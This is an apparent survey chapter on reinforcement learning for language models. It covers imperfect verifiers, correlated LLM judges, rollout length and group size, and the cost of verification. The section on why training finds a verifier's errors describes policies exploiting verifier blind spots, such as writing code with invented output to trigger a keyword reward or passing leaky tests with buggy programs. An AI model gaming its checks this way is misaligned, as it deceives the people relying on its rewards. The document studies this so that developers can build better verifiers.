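Let s be the share of correct rollouts that the verifier accepts, called the true-positive rate, and f the share of incorrect rollouts that it accepts, the false-positive rate. Assume for now that errors depend on nothing about a rollout except whether it is correct. A correct rollout then earns s on average and an incorrect one earns f, so

expected reward = f + (s − f) × c

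where c is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one. Subtracting the group average removes the constant f. What remains is the signal that a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by s − f. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same factor.

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.02, the factor is 0.93, which is close to 1, but most accepted rollouts can still be incorrect when p is low. In 10,000 rollouts on tasks with p = 0.01, the verifier accepts 95 of the 100 correct rollouts and 198 of the 9,900 incorrect ones, so only 95 of the 293 accepted rollouts, or 32%, are correct.

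How can the policy learn from rewards that are mostly mistaken? Under the assumption above, the 198 false positives are a random sample of wrong answers. They push the weights in no consistent direction, and over enough rollouts their effects cancel. The price is noise. If q is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts, and all rollouts have gradients of similar size, then matching the clarity of a perfect verifier takes roughly this many times as many rollouts:

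q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)(s − f)²)

The answer is 3.3 at p = 0.01 and 1.2 at p = 0.5. On hard tasks, fixing this verifier would therefore help more than tripling the number of rollouts, but on tasks of medium difficulty it would make little difference.

Dividing advantages by σ, the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, makes false positives shrink the average update further when successes are rare. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect rollouts becomes (s − f)/σ. False positives raise σ when successes are rare, which reduces the gap. At p = 0.01, the gap is 55% of its value with a perfect verifier, compared with 93% without the division.

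*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the extra weight GRPO gives to rare successes also goes to false positives. If only one rollout in a group of 16 is accepted, it gets an advantage of 3.9, whether or not it is correct. With the verifier above and p = 0.01, 38% of groups of 16 contain at least one accepted rollout, but only 15% contain a correct one. Cai and colleagues propose corrections based on estimated error rates, and note that rescaling the rewards would have no effect because GRPO's normalisation cancels it.

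In Rad and colleagues' model, the sign of s − f matters more than its size. If it is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point at zero when they added artificial noise to the rewards of a three-billion-parameter model learning to write Python.

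### Asking for several approvals

Accepting a rollout only if the verifier approves it three times seems to remove false positives with little extra checking. If the errors are independent, s falls to 0.95³ = 0.857 and f to 0.02³ = 0.000008. In the example, that leaves about 86 correct rollouts and, on average, fewer than 0.1 incorrect ones, so about 99.9% of the accepted rollouts are correct. The second and third checks run only on rollouts that passed the previous one, so they add 387 checks to the original 10,000. This 4% increase in checking reduces the number of rollouts needed from 3.3 times the ideal to 1.2 times.

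But real errors aren't independent. Suppose 100 of the 9,900 incorrect rollouts use a trick that the judge always misses, and the judge accepts 1% of the other 9,800. It accepts 198 incorrect rollouts in total, so f is still 0.02. After three checks, virtually none of the ordinary errors survive, but all 100 rollouts that use the trick do, so only 46% of the accepted rollouts are correct.

Panels of different models have this problem too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

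k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In a system for labelling products, *SynthAVE* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the same formula, three judges from one family would be worth about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families about 1.8. Neither study involved RL, and the figures will differ by task, but they suggest that adding a different kind of check usually helps more than repeating the same one.

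More rollouts may not average out the errors either. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between one rule-based verifier's errors on different rollouts in a group, so eight rollouts average out errors about as well as 1.7 independent ones would. Rollouts for the same problem often share an answer format, so a checker that can't parse the format rejects them together. Some of the correlation may reflect how hard each problem is, which Xin doesn't separate out.

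### When checking is easier than solving

Verification is a good use of inference when a model can judge an answer with less compute, or more reliably, than it can produce one. The AI researcher Jason Wei discusses this gap in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. For some tasks, checking is harder. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it improves health takes years.

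An answer key or a set of tests takes work to produce, but if it is right, every later rollout can use it. A strong model might spend a million tokens writing a test suite for a task that the policy will attempt hundreds of times. With rollouts of 100,000 tokens, those attempts use tens of millions of tokens, so the test suite adds little to the total.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five helpful properties: agreement on what counts as a good solution, fast checks, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a score that ranks solutions by quality. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

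This rule of thumb explains a lot, including why RL on language models took off in mathematics and programming. But the evidence for it is partly circular. Wei observes that AI has solved most benchmarks, but also that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to verify. Nor can ease of training be literally proportional to ease of verification. A ten-digit combination lock checks any guess at once, but guessing at random would take billions of attempts to open it, and the failures give no hint of the code. Some attempts have to succeed before a policy can learn from verification which ones work.

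Checks are also often easy only because they are incomplete. A test suite can reveal a bug with one failing input, but it samples too few of the possible inputs to show that a program has none. Passing the tests may be enough evidence of correctness when a person was trying to write correct code, but it is much less reliable when a policy has optimised the program to pass them.

### Why training finds a verifier's errors

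f is an average over the wrong answers that the policy currently writes. Training changes those answers, so f can change too, although the derivation above treated it as a constant.

The judge with a blind spot starts with 100 correct rollouts, 100 that use the trick and 9,800 other failures. On average, a correct rollout earns 0.95, one that uses the trick earns 1 and the other failures earn 0.01, so s − f is 0.93. Training makes both correct answers and tricks more common, with a slight preference for tricks. If the other failures disappear and correct answers and tricks remain equally common, every wrong answer is a trick, so f rises to 1 and s − f falls to −0.05. The judge hasn't changed, but it now rewards wrong answers more than right ones. Requiring three approvals would make matters worse, because a correct rollout would earn 0.86 on average and the trick would still earn 1.

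Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to an exact verifier for arithmetic problems and training two small models against it. Random errors only delayed learning, as Rad's model predicts, but systematic errors could do lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 and improvement stalled, because almost every rollout earned the reward. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the policy learned to write code with invented output, and its real accuracy collapsed. Accepting anything containing the word "Certainly" did less harm, since a model can add that word to a correct solution.

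The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer lowered the false-positive rate at the start but led to worse results than accepting them on both sides. For word triggers, the outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was initially and whether it went along with correct answers. A rare behaviour that conflicted with correct answers tended to die out. Egashira and colleagues also found that using the exact verifier at one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, while preventing a collapse required using it at one step in two. A verifier that needs too much compute to run on every rollout may therefore still be worth running occasionally.

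These patterns were artificial, and ordinary flaws may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models against weak but informative software tests and found that false positives did not become more common on average. But close to half of the reward wrongly given by the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified in advance.

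## Controlled experiments on longer and more numerous attempts

The best-known evidence for longer attempts comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained with RL alone from a base model (one that has only been through pre-training). *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew steadily longer, even though the reward depended only on a correct and properly formatted answer. The model began to write "wait" more often and to go back over its earlier steps.

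A correlation between response length and accuracy within one training run can't show that length caused the gain. Every update changed what the model wrote as well as how much, so better reasoning steps could have raised accuracy while the extra length did little. Many researchers nevertheless took the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reason, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

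One event in the run looks more like an experiment. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. But there was no second run that kept the old limit, so it's hard to say how much the change contributed. Part of the jump may also have come from letting the model finish answers that the old limit had cut off. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, points out that a truncated rollout earns no reward even if its reasoning was sound.

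### How training can lengthen answers without improving them

The original GRPO formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.001 per token, while one of 10,000 tokens gets −0.0001, so training discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

Liu and colleagues removed the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with each algorithm. Responses lengthened under both as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, made wrong answers much shorter and reached similar accuracy. Five popular implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization also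 divide by length, so they have the same bias.

Two other papers support the idea that the training method causes some of the growth in response length. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that a model wrote longer outputs after training on both correct and incorrect responses than after training on correct ones alone. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that responses lengthen because this lowers the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Its evidence is weaker because it is a correlation from a run on only four problems.

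A more direct test is to reward length and see whether accuracy improves. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) rewarded longer responses from a small model that answers questions about images. The responses became much longer, but accuracy barely changed. Large gains are also possible without longer responses. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a modified reward raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average response went from 1,171 tokens to 1,178. Standard GRPO doubled the length to 2,343 tokens, with a similar or smaller gain in score.

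Chat may need less reasoning than mathematics, however, and shortening a reasoning model's answers can lower its accuracy. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalised tokens that came after the first correct answer. An eight-billion-parameter model's responses became 28% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 1.6 points. A 32-billion-parameter model's responses became 40% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points. So some of the extra reasoning is useful, but training can also add many tokens that contribute almost nothing to accuracy.

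### Predicting a run from its early progress

Khatri and colleagues ran a controlled test of a higher length limit as part of a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their runs trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. Each step used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 problems, and each rollout could be up to about 14,000 tokens long. In a typical run, 64 GPUs generated rollouts and 16 updated the weights, so four-fifths of the GPUs did inference.

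Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same dataset, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted a curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R(C) is the pass rate at that point, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the asymptote. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1.92, a model that has used four times C_mid has made 93% of its eventual gain.

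The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The researchers preferred it to the power laws common in pre-training, which break down at low compute and gave less stable fits. When they fitted a power law to the first half of their largest run, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5%, and the real pass rate levelled off near 65%.

That largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and used their preferred recipe, ScaleRL. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest. A second long run trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, and a curve fitted to its first 16,000 hours continued to match the results up to 45,000 hours. Three repeats of a shorter run gave asymptotes within 0.015 of their average, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences in asymptote below about 0.02 as noise.

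They also compared in-flight updates with a form of asynchronous training in which the generators finish a large set of rollouts and the trainer makes several updates from it. In-flight updates reached the ceiling with clearly less compute, mainly because fewer GPUs sat idle. The ceiling was about the same or slightly higher. Letting the trainer run up to eight updates ahead worked as well as a limit of four. This is encouraging for long rollouts, which need some tolerance of stale data, but the rollouts tested here were fairly short.

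### What a higher length limit achieved

The table gives the fitted values for several of the runs. The baseline has a limit of 14,000 tokens, groups of 16 and 768 rollouts per step. Each other run on the small model changes one of these settings.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 32,000-token limit | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| 512 rollouts per step | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
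| 2,048 rollouts per step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Groups of 8 | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.585 |
| Groups of 24 | 3,054 | 2.22 | 0.590 |
| Groups of 32 | 2,936 | 2.07 | 0.595 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Raising the rollout limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the asymptote of the pass rate by 3.5 percentage points, but the model needed 4.4 times as much compute to make half of its eventual gain. If the starting pass rate was, for illustration, 30%, the fitted curves give about 60% with the shorter limit and 53% with the longer one after 16,000 GPU-hours. The curves cross at around 35,000 hours, and by 100,000 the longer limit leads by 64% to 61%. A developer who stopped both runs at 16,000 hours would have favored the shorter limit, which is the wrong choice for a budget well above 35,000 hours.

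This is the clearest evidence that longer attempts can improve the result of RL, not only its speed. The gain is larger than the noise between repeated runs, and the model with the longer limit also scored higher on AIME 2024. But the evidence comes from a single pair of settings. A model trained with a 32,000-token limit can also reason for longer at test time, so some of the gain may come from longer answers. A higher limit also truncates fewer rollouts. Khatri and colleagues found that training at the baseline batch size usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of rollouts hit the limit. In the run with the longer limit, this share peaked at about 4% and soon fell below 2%.

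Using 2,048 rollouts per step also raised the asymptote, to the same value as the longer limit and with almost the same C_mid. This is the study's closest comparison of longer attempts with more numerous ones. It is unclear whether the two gains would add up. Switching to Scout, a larger model, raised the asymptote by 10 points, and Scout exceeded the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, though the models may differ in pre-training as well as size.

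Some other influences on the asymptote had little to do with inference. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. This change made little difference to the small model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place, but the earlier gain shows that a numerical problem could easily obscure the effect of longer rollouts.

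### Lengthening in stages

If long limits slow early progress, training could start with a short limit and raise it later. *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, from the research project Agentica, describes doing this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's answers. Training had three stages, with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 24,000 tokens. AIME accuracy began at 22.9%, below the 28.8% the starting model could reach, probably because the 8,000-token limit cut off some answers. It was 33% after the first stage and 43% at the end. The page gives inconsistent figures for the end of the middle stage, but *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a later page from the same project, reports 38%. The later page also reports that a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 54% to 58% on a programming benchmark when its limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

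Luo, Tan and colleagues, who led the DeepScaleR work, report that it took 3,800 GPU-hours. They estimate that repeating R1's training at that model size, with a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, would take at least 70,000. Raising the token limit in stages can't by itself explain most of this 18-fold reduction, because the 70,000-hour estimate assumes about 8,000 steps, whereas DeepScaleR needed about 1,700 and began from a model that had already learned from R1. Group size also doubled from 8 to 16 when the limit first went up, so the improvement in the middle stage has at least two possible causes.

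Later work suggests that the best schedule depends on the model. *FastCuRL* (2025) tried several limits on DeepScaleR's starting model and got better results with 16,000 tokens than with 8,000 or 24,000. In *POLARIS*, An, Xie and colleagues applied DeepScaleR's recipe to stronger Qwen3 models and saw only marginal gains or even declines. They warn that a short first stage is risky and recommend starting at the model's full suggested length if compute allows. The likely reason is that a tight limit does more harm to a model that already reasons at length. They trained their own four-billion-parameter model in stages of 40,000, 48,000 and 52,000 tokens, which took ten days on 32 GPUs.

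Even when the token limit is high, most rollouts may fall well short of it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* describes one run where responses settled at about 9,000 tokens under a 24,000-token limit, and another where they settled at about 5,000 under a 16,000-token limit. In *POLARIS*, fewer than 10% of rollouts reached the 52,000-token limit, so the model had little practice at that length. When it wrote more than 32,000 tokens on AIME problems, only 26% of its answers were correct.

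Harder problems tend to need longer answers, which would lower that figure in any case. But An and colleagues raised it to over 50% without further training, by adjusting how the model encodes each token's position. This gave them much of the benefit of long reasoning without long rollouts during training, so it is an alternative to using cheaper inference for longer rollouts.

Unsuccessful rollouts can also use most of the extra tokens. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes raising the output limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in five stages. Training became unstable towards the end of each stage. The developers traced this to unsuccessful rollouts, which were lengthening much faster than successful ones and reaching the limit first.

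### How many attempts per problem

The previous section's arithmetic couldn't settle how large a group should be. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) addressed the question experimentally in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs and three models with four to eight billion parameters. They measured compute in rollouts and divided it into three parts:

C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems in each step, n is the group size and M is the number of updates. With a budget of one million rollouts and 32 problems per step, groups of 8 allow about 3,900 updates, while groups of 512 allow 61. Cheng and colleagues tried groups from 8 to 2,048 to find the size with the best validation score at each budget.

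Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while larger ones started slowly and kept improving for longer. The best group size therefore rose with the budget, but only up to a point. On easy problems, which the main model initially solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, the best size stopped rising at 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better. On hard problems, which the model solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best size levelled off sooner, and groups of 512 ended with lower scores than smaller groups.

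The result for hard problems is surprising because a larger group is more likely to contain the rare success that GRPO needs. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups also use a lot of compute on problems the policy keeps failing. Smaller groups allow more updates, which can improve the policy on problems it already sometimes solves.

Two further measures show what larger groups achieve. Best@4 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts, and worst@4 is the share with all four correct. On easy problems, larger groups mainly improved worst@4, because they made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On hard problems, they mainly improved best@4, because they helped the model solve problems it had been failing. On problems where the starting model had failed all 128 attempts, large groups raised best@4 but lowered worst@4.

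In theory, making more updates with small groups is better for a single problem. But when training on many problems, an update that helps with one can hurt performance on another. In runs with groups of 8, the success rate on some of the easy problems fell almost to zero. Progress was more even with groups of 128 at the same compute.

The benefit of large groups seems to come from learning from more attempts rather than from having a more accurate average to compare each rollout with. Cheng and colleagues generated 256 rollouts per problem, used all of them to calculate the average, and trained on a random 64. This worked about as well as ordinary groups of 64 and worse than training on all 256.

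The best group size depends on the model and the data. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, groups of 256 did best, and groups of 512 led to overfitting: the model improved on its training problems but got worse on new ones. On easy problems, the other two models stopped improving or got worse with groups of 128. A developer therefore can't assume that 512 is the best size for another model or dataset, although the pattern of growth followed by saturation appeared throughout.

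### Reconciling the results on group size

Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect from group size, but they compared only groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32. The fitted asymptotes range from 0.585 to 0.610 with no steady trend. They also kept the total at 768 rollouts per step, so the number of problems per step fell from 96 with groups of 8 to 24 with groups of 32.

In their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues kept the number of problems at 32, so the total grew from 256 rollouts per step with groups of 8 to 16,384 with groups of 512. Khatri and colleagues found that more rollouts per step raise the asymptote, so some of the apparent benefit of large groups may come from the larger total.

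It probably isn't the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues also ran comparisons with a fixed total number of rollouts per step, such as 8,192. On easy problems, the best choice still shifted towards larger groups and fewer problems as the number of updates increased. Hard problems showed no consistent trend. When they varied one quantity at a time on easy problems, group size changed the score by up to 9.2% and the number of problems changed it by only 1.9%. On hard problems, the corresponding figures were 3.1% and 2.2%.

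The two studies are therefore compatible. With several hundred rollouts per step, a developer can choose a group size between 8 and 32 largely for convenience. If cheaper inference allows thousands of rollouts per step, much larger groups are worth trying, especially on problems the policy sometimes solves. Khatri and colleagues expected that differences might appear with more than about 2,000 rollouts per step.

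A developer can also spend additional rollouts on a longer run. Khatri and colleagues describe *ProRL* (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours. The model rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks, but the run needed several measures to keep it stable, including occasional resets of the policy. Cheng and colleagues report that *BroRL* found larger groups could restart progress after longer training had stopped helping. In their own curves, small groups likewise reach a plateau that larger groups pass.

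### Beyond short mathematics problems

This evidence comes mainly from mathematics, and the benefits may be smaller elsewhere. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that staged lengthening brought little improvement on logic puzzles. When Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and programming together, the S-shaped curve fitted both, but they didn't vary the length limit in that run.

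Some experiments lengthen the model's input rather than its output. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained on code tasks with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, then raised this limit to 24,000 while keeping the output limit at 16,000. Starting directly at 24,000 led to worse final performance, which its developers attribute to the model's initial difficulty in combining information across a long input. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) trained on questions about documents in stages of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, but limited each response to 2,048 tokens. As the cost arithmetic showed, reading tokens costs much less than writing them, so these runs provide little evidence about the value of long rollouts.

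None of these experiments varied rollout length on agentic tasks, where the theoretical case for longer rollouts is strongest. Xiaomi's agentic rollouts averaged 110,000 tokens or more, over three times the longest limit in Khatri and colleagues' study and at least 13 times the 8,192-token limit in Cheng and colleagues' main experiments. The controlled comparisons also mostly used small models. Scout is the main exception, but its long run didn't vary length or group size.

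Progress on held-out problems from the training dataset doesn't guarantee progress elsewhere. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with fewer rollouts per step, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while the held-out pass rate kept rising. Allowing longer attempts and more rollouts per step did improve AIME 2024 scores, as did larger groups in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but AIME covers only mathematics, so these gains don't show whether other subjects would benefit.

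### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably (called "sharpening"). If RL only sharpens, the base model's abilities limit what training can achieve, and extra inference mainly helps training reach that limit.

Liu and colleagues provide some of the evidence for sharpening. They found that the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero already wrote "wait" and "Aha" and checked its own work on mathematics problems. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers with such reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. They also found that the wording around a question could make a base model score far below its ability. A small Qwen2.5 mathematics model averaged 7.9% on five benchmarks with the instructions used for R1-Zero and 33.1% with the question alone. RL brought it to around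 40% under either condition, so about 25 of the 32 points gained with R1-Zero's instructions only recovered performance the model already had when given the question alone.

In another experiment, training the same model on grade-school problems nearly doubled its accuracy on harder tests, which suggests that RL was reinforcing good habits rather than teaching new mathematics. RL barely improved a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but worked much better after the researchers pre-trained the model further on mathematics.

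By contrast, *ProRL* found solution strategies beyond those of its base model, according to Khatri and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues' results on hard problems are consistent with this. Larger groups increased the number of problems that the model could solve at all, even among those that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts.

But a model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, it will fail 128 times in a row 53% of the time. GRPO also needs at least one success before it can learn from a problem directly, so when a model solves a new problem after training, either it could already solve the problem occasionally or training on other problems made it able to. Finding out which would require many more attempts from the base model, and with enough attempts it will eventually get some answers right by luck, especially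 when the answer is a short number.

The distinction becomes less useful for longer tasks. Suppose a task has five independent steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the task once in 100,000 attempts on average. If training on shorter tasks raises each step to 90%, the model will complete the task 59% of the time. Training only sharpened steps the base model could already do, but no practical number of attempts would have shown that the base model could do the full task.

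## Controlled experiments on verification by language models

Most of the experiments with longer or more attempts used a program to check answers, so verification took almost no compute. A language model used as the verifier can check more carefully by using more tokens. For RL, whether this extra checking makes the verifier more accurate is a separate question from whether it improves a policy trained on the verifier's rewards.

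### Ways to check a rollout and what they cost

The cheapest way to check a rollout with a language model is to have the model give it a single score. The model reads the task and the rollout, then writes one token, such as "yes" or "7". Nearly all the cost comes from reading, which is much cheaper per token than writing.

A judge can also write a critique before giving its verdict. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, measured an average of 2,560 tokens for such a check on mathematics solutions. A vote over 16 checks would use about 41,000 tokens, or fewer if they share a cached prompt. In step-by-step checking, the judge marks each step of the solution as correct or incorrect, with or without an explanation. The marks alone add a few tokens per step, but the explanations can be as long as a full critique.

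For work with no single right answer, developers often use a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for the task. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something the answer should avoid. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If the weights are 5, 3 and −4, an answer that meets the first and third criteria gets a reward of (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125.

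The number of criteria per call affects the cost. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of grading answers to health questions. Claude Opus 4.6, judging one criterion at a time, used 21,321 tokens per answer. The open-weight model Gemma 4 26B, judging up to three at a time with less reasoning, used 5,514. The price differed much more, at $133.20 and $0.45 per thousand answers, mainly because Gemma's tokens are cheaper.

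Some verifiers can use tools to run code or open files. In AgentV-RL, a forward agent follows the solution from the problem to the answer, checking that each step justifies the next. A backward agent starts from the answer and checks that it satisfies every condition in the problem. Each agent plans its checks, carries them out with Python where useful, and gives a verdict. Together they averaged 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds per solution, compared with 119 seconds for a single critique.

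Checking an agent's work can cost more than the work itself. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier that resends the whole record of the agent's work for every criterion. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, each request contained about 357,000 tokens, and grading one task cost $189.

### When more checking makes a verifier more accurate

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, varied the amount of checking while keeping the model that did it the same. They used the extra checks to produce training data for a smaller verifier:

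1. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems.
2. A 32-billion-parameter model checked every step of each solution 16 times, without seeing the right answer.
3. The researchers took a majority vote on each step and kept one written check that matched the majority throughout.
4. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model on these checks, so that it could judge a solution in one pass.

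They tested the resulting verifiers on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step. The F1 score balances accuracy on correct and flawed solutions. Training on voted labels instead of labels from single checks raised the score from 63.9 to 67.5 for a verifier that only marks steps, and from 59.8 to 65.7 for one that also explains each mark.

Both verifiers also did better than versions trained on labels from a model that had seen the right answer, which scored 66.4 and 63.2. The researchers suggest that knowing the answer made the labelling model too lenient on flawed steps that led to it. Another method, in which the 32-billion-parameter model critiqued and revised its own check, scored 65.8 and 62.1. It needed three passes instead of 16, so it may use tokens more efficiently.

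Voting required about a million checks but was done only once. The smaller verifier then makes a single pass over each rollout in RL, which spreads the initial compute over the whole training run.

#### Scores, repeats and criteria

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that language-model judges often discard information in the probabilities they assign to scores. An ordinary judge reports its most likely score. If it gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, it reports 4. Kwok and colleagues instead take the average weighted by probability, which is 4.4 in this example. They also average over repeated evaluations and separate criteria.

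They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long command-line tasks. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher than the failed one.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 score levels instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% | unchanged |
| 3 criteria instead of 1 | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% | 3 times as many |
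| 16 repeats instead of 1 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 16 times as many |

Averaging scores helped most and required no extra evaluations. Repeating the evaluation 16 times added less, as one would expect if a judge's errors are correlated. A single evaluation with averaged scores was about as accurate as 16 evaluations by an ordinary judge.

Finer scores also break ties, though not always correctly. In 100 evaluations of one pair of attempts at a database task, an ordinary judge using a five-point scale scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. The averaged score on a 20-point scale was higher for the correct attempt 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times. Breaking ties could let GRPO learn from groups in which every attempt would otherwise get the same score, but some of the added signal would be wrong.

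#### Tools and combinations of verifiers

Zhang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter verifier on 15,000 example checks, then trained it with RL on 50,000 more, rewarding correct verdicts. They tested it by having it choose the best of 128 solutions to each problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, its choices were right 79.0% of the time, while the original model, reasoning in a single pass, scored 72.4%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the scores were 53.3% and 36.7%, a difference of five problems.

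The forward and backward agents each performed well alone, using about half as many tokens as the two together. Even without tools, the trained verifier clearly beat the original model, so training accounts for some of the gain. The comparison doesn't show that a check with tools beats three or four ordinary critiques that use the same total number of tokens.

Another option is to combine many weak verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) used 33 judges and reward models (models that output a score directly) to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a simple average gave poor verifiers too much influence. Weights fitted to a fully labelled dataset improved on the simple average by up to 11.2 points.

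Full labels are rarely available, so the Weaver method estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. If the verifiers' errors are independent, two accurate verifiers will agree more often than two that guess. Weaver uses labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often answers are correct. With Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks.

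The assumption of independence is doubtful, given the correlations between judges described earlier, but the method worked well in these tests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the ensemble. It retained 98.7% of the ensemble's accuracy and reduced verification compute by up to 99.97%, so an RL run could use it on every rollout. But they tested it on choosing among finished answers, which doesn't show how accurate it would remain if a policy were trained against it.

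#### Rubrics for office work

Dücker and colleagues studied tasks that take an investment banker about five hours and produce spreadsheets, slides and other documents. Two bankers judged 2,464 criteria across 24 rollouts, agreeing on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The researchers built Gandalf, a verifier agent that can open the files, run code and decide what to inspect for each criterion.

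The table shows the effect of giving Gandalf fewer criteria to judge in each session. F1 here combines the share of unmet criteria that the verifier finds with how often it is right when it reports one.

| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost of grading all 24 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

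Spending more on grading helped slightly at first and then stopped helping. Generating the rollouts cost $14.36, and the most expensive grading cost five times as much.

The verifier's design mattered more than the amount spent. Gandalf scored 0.883 for $14.00 with the small GPT-5.4-Mini model, while Archipelago, which converts documents to text and judges each criterion separately, scored 0.765 for $144.64 with the larger GPT-5.4. Gandalf did about as well without the environment's specialised data tools, probably because the agent being graded had already saved the relevant data in its files. Dücker and colleagues did not test whether more accurate grading trains better agents.

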